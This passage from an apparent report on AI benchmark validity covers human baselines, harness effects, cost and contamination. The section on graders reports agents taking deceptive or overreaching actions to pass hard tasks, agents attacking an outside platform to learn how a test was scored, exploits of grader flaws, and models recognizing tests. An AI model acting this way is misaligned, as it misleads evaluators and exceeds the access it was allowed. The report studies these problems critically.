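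Taking the best attempt at each task, as *TasteVal* does, also creates a composite expert. If one researcher does best on half the tasks and another does best on the other half, the reference score is higher than either researcher's overall score.

### How ARC-AGI-3 changed its baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions with 458 members of the public at a testing center in San Francisco. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 486.) Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, limited to 30 minutes, but could restart a level. They received the same information as the AI systems and had no scratch pad or code tools.

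Several of these details could affect the human score. The bonus rewarded finishing a game, while the benchmark's score also depends on using few actions. Some participants rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones to try more easy ones, so the foundation excluded their sessions. Each participant tried about nine games. Every game was new to them, but by the last one they had some practice at working out a game without instructions.

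When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded the best player as a possible outlier. It switched to the median on April 14, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), mainly because one or two lucky players could set a standard that a good player would miss. On at least one level, an early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, and players had no way to know this when they chose.

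The new baseline is the "upper median" of the people who completed the level. In ARC Prize's examples, this is third place among either four or five finishers.

Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 35, 38, 40, 48, 55, 70 and 95 actions, and an AI system needs 50. The level score is the square of the ratio of the human action count to the system's.

| Baseline | Human actions | System's score |
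|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 25 | (25 ÷ 50)² = 25% |
| Upper median of ten finishers (sixth place) | 40 | (40 ÷ 50)² = 64% |
| Upper median if the slowest four give up (fourth of six) | 35 | (35 ÷ 50)² = 49% |

Changing the baseline raises the system's score from 25% to 64%. The last row shows a side effect of ignoring people who don't finish. If the slowest players give up, the typical finisher is faster, so the system's score falls even though the level has proved harder for people.

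ARC Prize reported that its scoring changes shifted scores by only half a percentage point overall, but the leading models scored close to zero at the time. The choice of human baseline matters more for a system that finishes most levels. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat the median finisher on 96% of levels. It could not have beaten the second-best player on more levels than that, and would probably have done so on fewer.

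The two baselines are identical on levels that only two or three people finish, because the upper median is then second place, as under the old rule. This applies to the last level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

### Why the average tester scores 48%

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Both figures can be right, because the 100% figure is about whether anyone finishes a game, while the 48% average measures how well a typical person plays.

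A game counts as solvable if at least two of about ten people who try it finish. The foundation tested 414 candidate games this way and revised or dropped those that failed, so the 100% figure results from how it selected the games. The rule is also fairly lenient. If each of ten people had only a 10% chance of finishing a game, the game would still have a 26% chance of passing.

Completion rates varied widely among the public games. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

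The scoring formula then gives zero for unfinished levels and deducts points from anyone slower than the baseline. If the invented level were a complete game, with scores capped at 100%, the ten players would average 77% even though they all finish. If the slowest four gave up, the average would drop to 56%.

A score of 100% therefore means completing every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical person who completed that level. Hardly anyone would manage that, partly because the people who reach the late levels tend to be better players. A system can do better than the average tester and still score far below 100%.

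GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, which is 62 points short of a perfect score but only about 10 points below the average tester's 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the foundation's published completion rates make 48% plausible. The average tester would probably score lower on the private games, which are harder, so the official leaderboard needs its own human average.

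### METR's skilled workers

A representative sample of adults like DeepMind's would be of little use to METR. One of METR's tasks is to speed up a financial program by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Most adults could not do this, and an expert needs about eight hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR timed its professionals. METR recorded their screens and paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. It excluded attempts at its main set of tasks that used forbidden AI tools.

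Even these professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts in the two sets with the longer tasks. METR bases a task's length only on the times of successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, it counts as a two-hour task. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the time horizons of the AI systems that complete them.

Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many people seemed to give up out of boredom, because they were interrupted, or because the pay scheme made it more profitable to move on to another task. The researchers calculated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the workers, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low. By the same method, a system with a two-hour horizon would already be ahead of the people who set the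 standard.

People work much more slowly on software projects they don't know. METR gave outside workers real problems from its own software that its staff had also solved, and the outside workers took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a staff member needed 5 minutes and an outside worker needed 81. The AI systems' results matched the outside workers' times better than the staff's, so an AI system with a one-hour horizon may only be able to do what an employee who knows the project does in a few minutes.

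METR (2026) says that top engineers would be faster than its workers, and that other reasonable ways of timing people could change the horizons by more than 25%. The human data are also weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

### Common faults in human baselines

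ARC Prize and METR at least publish enough detail for outsiders to find these problems. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found widespread faults in the human baselines used to evaluate AI. Researchers often test few people, or whoever is easiest to recruit. They give people and models different sets of questions, and they don't report how uncertain the human score is.

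*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems had outscored people on six of them. On one test, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, a leading system scored 92.4% and people scored 89%. But the people had answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test. This gives the human score a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the system's lead could be due to chance.

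The human score on that test was also based on the majority vote of five workers, which can be much more accurate than a typical individual. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. On another SuperGLUE test, the researchers averaged the scores of individuals instead. Both kinds of score went into the same leaderboard as "human performance."

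Pay also varied, from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where researchers disclosed it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the lowest rate helps explain why people scored so far below the systems on the test with that rate. Low pay lowers human scores while majority voting raises them, so no simple correction works for all human baselines.

Disclosing details of the human baseline would help, as disclosure does for SPEC. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people they tested, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also state what resources people could use and how the human test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why.

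### Abilities beyond the human range

Even a carefully measured human reference becomes less useful once systems pass it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its more generous harness, so even a much better system could gain at most 0.1 percentage points. The foundation's solvability rule also excludes games that only a machine could finish. METR has a similar problem, since a task that no person has completed has no measured human time.

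The world-population scale goes further but also has an upper limit. With a base of 10 and about eight billion people, a question that exactly one living person could answer would be just below level 10. The scale cannot distinguish between questions that nobody can answer.

Comparison with humans works even less well for abilities that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues give two examples, perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. Almost any working lidar system would outperform 100% of people, so outperforming them doesn't show that the system is good. Language models also receive text without having to see or hear it. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand such text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page, but this sets only a minimum.

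One alternative is ADeLe, the set of demand scales from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A system's ability on these scales does not depend on which people or other models take the test, so such a scale could extend past the best human if testers can write hard enough questions and check the answers.

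## What exactly is tested, and how speed and cost count

Unlike a person, a language model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game remembers nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends the earlier text back to it. Whoever writes the harness decides what the model can remember, which tools it has and how long it can keep trying. A score therefore measures the model together with its harness, tools and budget, and changing any of these can change the result.

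### How two settings tripled a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. In July 2026, its researchers examined some of the attempts and found that the model reasoned at length about each move and made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

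Models like Sol write out reasoning that the user doesn't see before replying. The harness discarded this reasoning after every move. On the next move, Sol had a record of its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. In a longer game, Sol could lose the early moves that had shown it what the controls did.

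OpenAI then reran the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every move. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

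Sol scored even higher on the same games, 95.35%, with Schema, a harness that Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3. Under Schema, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against the game so far, and uses the program to plan. The score is somewhat inflated, because whenever Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even at the same setting, a system equally likely to score 40 or 90 on a game would see its average rise from 65 to 77.5 if every 40 were rerun once and the better score kept. Still, reruns alone are very unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 95%.

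### The same models with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two setups. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes between moves. The "provider adapter" uses the context features the developer designed for the model, which for OpenAI are preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score: standard | Score: adapter | Cost: standard | Cost: adapter |
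|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 61-point gain with reasoning off presumably comes from how the adapter handles the game's history, since there should be no private reasoning to preserve.

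Oddly, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none under the standard harness. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off writes out its intermediate steps in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may generate the same steps in its private reasoning, which the harness does not keep.

Newer models show similar gaps between their standard and adapter scores. In December, Faisal reported both scores for two of these models, but only the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without identifying the harness. The scores listed there for the other two models match their adapter scores, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too.

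| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |

Which model is best at unfamiliar games depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra comes first with the adapter.

### Comparisons that mix test conditions

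When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin notes that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent 92-point jump came from changing the test conditions.

Other comparisons mix different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the two sets aren't interchangeable. It isn't clear which set is harder, because the foundation's paper says the private games are harder, but ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games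 are harder than the semi-private ones.

NVIDIA (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for AVO, a general coding agent that the company first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. Opus 5, running inside AVO, completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA compares this with a baseline of 30%, the official score reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) as 30.16%. AVO surely helped a great deal, but exactly how much is uncertain without a baseline on the public games.

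Harnesses and tools also affect scores outside ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives results for GDP.pdf, a test with 100 prompts about real PDF documents. Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them under the strict scoring rule. An internal harness raised this to 72.7%, and tools for running Python code raised it to 87.6%.

It is sometimes unclear which model a test has measured. Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5 from answering some requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the coding product Claude Code passed these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal, and could either retry with Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. They made different but reasonable choices about which system to measure. Some chose a "pure" test of Fable 5's own abilities, and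 others a "practical" test of what a customer would get.

### Whether a general system should need a special harness

The ARC Prize Foundation originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it thought a future AGI would not need outside help designed for each new task. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this with an experiment in which the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on all 25. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

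The model won TR87 once it had a suitable strategy, which shows that it could read the screen and send its moves correctly. The evidence is weaker for the foundation's other conclusion, that success on games a harness designer has seen doesn't carry over to new ones. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the designers worked from, so their harness helped with at least one new game. A fairer conclusion is that such help is unreliable. BP35 is also a hard game, which only 2 of 14 people finished.

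OpenAI argues that testers should use settings that match how people use its models. It trains the models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products. A test that removes this reasoning may be a poor guide to what a customer would experience. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but ARC Prize confirmed in its own runs with Astra that the settings matter.

The comparison with people also favors OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's policy is to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure as far as possible, and the human players could remember their earlier thoughts after each move. But in a separate run with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it built one program to find routes, another for combat and another to predict where patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats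 these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The standard harness does let a model keep notes, because its whole reply carries over to the next turn, as the prompt states. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows how high a model can score with good notes. The gap between the harnesses therefore partly measures how well a model decides what to write down. That skill would help the hypothetical office system that retains nothing by Monday, but it is different from learning a game quickly.

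The positions moved closer together after OpenAI published its experiment. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company makes available to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He thus effectively conceded that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but accepted this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

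ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The adapter shows what a model can do with the support its developer provides, while the standard harness currently distinguishes better between models. The three models in the table above score within 3 points of one another with the adapter but are spread over 31 points without it.

What counts as part of the model rather than the harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first added to GPT-3. OpenAI later developed it internally and sold it as part of the model o1. The foundation expects the most general harness ideas to be built into models in the same way.

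### What SPEC's base and peak results suggest

SPEC has a similar problem, since a vendor's compiler tuning can make a processor look faster. It therefore separates base results, which use one common set of optimizations, from peak results, which are tuned program by program.

The adapter is closer to SPEC's base result than to its peak result. For base, SPEC lets each vendor choose its own compiler and settings, as long as they are the same for every program. OpenAI's settings are likewise the same for every game. The standard harness is stricter than base, as if SPEC required every vendor to use the same compiler. A harness with separate instructions for each game would be like peak. One that helps only on ARC-AGI-3 would be like the optimizations that SPEC bans because they work only on its own test programs.

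Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models get no extra tools, such as code execution, unless the published configuration includes them. Testers don't turn on web search, because a model's searches could leak the semi-private games. Each score comes from a single run, and ARC Prize calculates cost at retail prices. It also publishes its testing code and replays of the models' moves.

These rules are less settled than SPEC's. The policy requires a harness label on every ARC-AGI-3 result, but the *Results* list has none for GPT-5.6's 7.78% or GPT-6's 99.95%. The policy also limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but each of the 12 Astra runs cost at least $17,000. Even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so nobody outside the company can check what the model carried from one move to the next.

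### Score against dollars

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, because the foundation regards using few resources as part of intelligence. A line connects each model's results at different reasoning settings. Without the cost axis, a developer could raise a model's score by spending more on computing and present the gain as an improvement in the model itself.

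When systems are compared on both score and cost, some clearly beat others and some can't be ranked. In 2025, ARC Prize's *which ai reasoning model is best* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.83 per task, while o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55. o3 was better on both measures, though the difference in score is small enough to be due to chance. Astra's two best adapter runs are harder to rank. The high setting scored 1.3 points more than the maximum setting but cost about $1,500 more, so the better choice depends on whether those points are worth that much to the buyer.

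Astra mostly cost less to run when it reasoned more. With the standard harness, its run at maximum effort cost about half as much as its run without reasoning. A likely reason is that the company charges for every request, and a model that can solve a game finishes it in few moves, while one that can't continues until the tester stops it. The official July runs show the same pattern. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% for $20,700, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% for $25,100. In a test with many steps, cost therefore partly reflects ability.

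People still cost less than Astra. At $115 per session, ARC Prize paid them $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. Astra's cheapest run cost $315 per game ($17,332 ÷ 55), about 25 times the session pay per game. But people finished only 42% of their attempts on the public games. At that rate, each finished game costs about $30 in session pay plus the $5 bonus. Astra finishes nearly all its games, so its cost per finished game is only about nine times the human cost.

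ARC Prize also estimates the energy cost of human play. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize considers this a closer comparison with AI than the players' pay. By this measure, Astra is about 470,000 times as expensive as a human, but that ratio compares the cost of electricity alone with a retail price that also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit. A fair comparison would need the amount of electricity Astra used, which can't be worked out from the price.

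### Response speed

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a system gets the same score whether it thinks for a second or a day before a move. In practice, the time can differ greatly. ARC Prize's adapter runs with Astra were about 3.7 times as fast overall as the standard runs. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

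DeepMind proposes measuring speed for every faculty without treating speed as a faculty itself. Differences in speed are then reported separately from ability. If one score combined the two, it would fall whenever the network was slow.

For some jobs, though, a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Suppose one system translates 95% of sentences correctly but only 60% correctly within two seconds, while another translates 85% correctly and always finishes within two seconds. The first is better for translating a book, and the second for interpreting a phone call. A benchmark for interpreting could set a time limit and score only the correct answers that arrive within it. This reverses MLPerf's design, which sets a minimum accuracy and scores speed.

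Speed can also affect a score indirectly when a test has a fixed budget. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Frieder's system had nine hours on one graphics card. Its model had 176 billion parameters, so Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest with three bits per number. Speculative decoding, which MLPerf also allows in some tests, sped up the output. A faster system can try more moves, or do more computation for each one, before time runs out.

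### The falling cost of a fixed score

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Like MLPerf, Epoch AI held quality fixed and measured what it took to reach it.

Cost declines on individual tests can differ greatly from the average. Epoch AI reports that the cost per question of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a 13-fold yearly decline.

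A claim that AI is too expensive to replace people at some task can therefore go out of date within months, even if no model gets better at the task. If the cost of playing ARC-AGI-3 at Astra's level also fell 13-fold a year, it would match what ARC Prize paid its human players in about 10 months if their pay is counted per finished game, or 15 months if it is counted per attempt. ARC-AGI-3 has existed only since March 2026, too short a time to tell whether its costs will follow that trend.

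## How a test score can stop meaning general ability

Publishing the tasks spoils a test of novelty much more easily than a speed test, but people can game speed tests too. In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler contained an optimization aimed at a single program, a document converter, in SPEC CPU 2017, the predecessor of the current suites. One affected result, for an xFusion server, was published in April 2023 (SPEC, 2023). SPEC later added a note to it saying that the compiler used "a priori knowledge" of the program's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC left the old results online for reference but stopped publishing new ones that relied on the optimization. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* counts more than 2,600 results with this note.

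ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an affected server with a newer one that had slightly faster Intel chips and a compiler without the optimization. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and clearly slower on the tenth, the one Intel's compiler had targeted. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimization raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, doubling the result on one of the ten programs multiplies the score by the tenth root of 2, a gain of only about 7%.

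The rules for SPEC CPU 2026 ban such "benchmark specials" and describe how to identify them. One way to clear an optimization is to show that it speeds up part of an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimization on and off. This tests whether the improvement carries over to work outside the benchmark, which is also what we want to know about an AI system's score. The test is easier for SPEC because an engineer can turn off an optimization and run the program again, but to measure the effect of training a language model on a particular kind of puzzle, a company would have to train a second model without those puzzles.

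### Contamination and lookalike tasks

Contamination can be accidental, because companies train their models on enormous amounts of public text and code, which can include test questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

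More direct evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 bugs are from public software projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about each bug over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three had memorized at least some of the tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of the description and the original fix, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word.

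Keeping the tasks secret prevents this kind of memorization, but developers can still train a model on large numbers of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this for the earlier grid puzzles. A model generates new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. The developer can repeat this cycle until the model has trained on millions of puzzles.

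Keeping the test secret doesn't help much here. Suppose each puzzle uses one of 10,000 equally likely rules. A developer who generates 10,000 random puzzles will cover about 63% of the rules, and one who generates 50,000 will cover more than 99%. A model trained on the larger set will have practiced almost every rule in the secret test, even if no puzzles were leaked.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models were trained on ARC-like data. Its main evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives the model the puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colors. The reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits.

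Gemini must have learned the color code in training, possibly from the public puzzles or from programs that display them, so its knowledge of the code doesn't show how much it trained on the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledges not knowing whether the training was intentional or exactly how much it helped.

Training on public puzzles can be legitimate. OpenAI trained o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, which the foundation had published for that purpose. But practice changes what a score means. By Chollet's measure, a system that needed a million practice puzzles is less intelligent than one that needed ten, even if their scores are the same.

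### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Mistakes in the tasks can also distort a score. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such mistakes. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same.

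OpenAI had looked again at 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. A fix that worked but used another name failed.
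- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure is higher than the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a good model had trouble with. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16% of the full 500. A programmer who failed these and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room for honest improvement.

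A model that remembers the original fix can still pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting and decided to add it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of these projects' history rather than better programming.

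Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. SWE-bench Verified may still be good enough for MLPerf Endpoints, which uses it only to check that serving a model faster hasn't made it worse. Any answers the model has memorized are the same before and after, so contamination matters much less for that comparison.

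### Saturation, fooled graders and recognized tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded four of the benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

Saturation gives errors in the test more influence over the ranking. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly will score 97%. A system that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it saw them in training, but it will rank higher.

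Automatic graders can accept work that doesn't do the task, the opposite of the problem with the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified. They check for signs of success, such as a passed test or a file with the right contents, which a system may find a way to produce without doing the task. METR (2026) found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside platform during a test were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

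If a system solves 50 of 100 tasks and exploits flaws in the grader to pass another 10, it scores 60%, which is 10 points too high. A more capable system may also be better at finding such flaws, so this error can grow as systems improve. People can review suspicious runs, as METR does for its time horizons, but this takes time and they may miss some exploits.

A system may also recognize that it is being tested. SPEC's rules forbid compilers from detecting a SPEC program, for example by name, and treating it differently. Engineers would have to build that detection into a compiler, but a language model can learn what tests look like from its training data. In the `edit_only` case, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

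A system that recognizes a test could try harder than usual, hold back, or behave more carefully than it would at work. This is a bigger problem for tests of honesty or caution than for tests of skill, because a system may be able to behave well just for the test, but knowing that a puzzle is part of a test doesn't give it the skill to solve it.

### Construct validity

These failures reduce a test's construct validity, which is the degree to which its score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and general intelligence is a similar case.

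Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school math. It is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, which people also use it to measure. An AGI benchmark requires a much broader inference, from some games or office tasks to nearly everything people can do.

Bean and colleagues checked how well researchers justify such claims. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere:

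- About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of these definitions (47.8%) were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- About 38% reused material from human exams or existing benchmarks, which makes contamination more likely. Exam questions can also be unrepresentative. The AIME math competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.
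- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Only 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Without statistics such as a margin of error, a small lead can look meaningful when it isn't. On a test with 500 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

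The review covers only academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out most company benchmarks and all the later benchmarks in this report. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, but the gaps are so large that a few disputed judgments are unlikely to change the main pattern.

One way to test validity is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two tests of reasoning should produce similar rankings, while a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge should produce less similar ones. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues checked both on 48 benchmarks, after excluding eight for saturation or formatting problems.

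Researchers found that tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge often ranked models as similarly as two tests of reasoning did. When they tried to predict which questions each model would get right, a single ability score for each model worked almost as well as separate scores for reasoning and knowledge. A company that reports progress on both kinds of test may therefore be reporting the same improvement twice.

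The format of a test, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI, also mattered. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did.

Some tests appear to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, for example, is meant to test social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores agree more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

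These results show that a test's name is poor evidence of what it measures. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in machines, because Desai and colleagues did not correct for some models being better at everything. ARC Prize says that its games isolate abstract reasoning and that they make the same demands as real-world tasks. To check the second claim, researchers would need to see whether systems that do well in the games also do well at unfamiliar work.

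### What the remedies cost

Keeping test tasks secret helps prevent contamination. If the secret tasks also differ from the public ones, as in ARC-AGI-3, they offer some defense against training on lookalike tasks, because even a developer who generates a large number of variations on the public games will miss many of the ideas in the private set.

Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading the problems and their tests, but only the ARC Prize Foundation and a few partners can inspect the foundation's private games that way. A test also becomes a little less secret each time someone uses it. The foundation's fully private games never reach a company's computers, which makes them safer than its semi-private ones but also means the largest commercial models can't be tested on them.

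Researchers can add a canary string to public material. This unique piece of text lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Adding one takes almost no effort, but the method works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't catch lookalike tasks or copies that lack the string.

It also helps if someone other than the developer runs the test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed five scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the math score of a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves.

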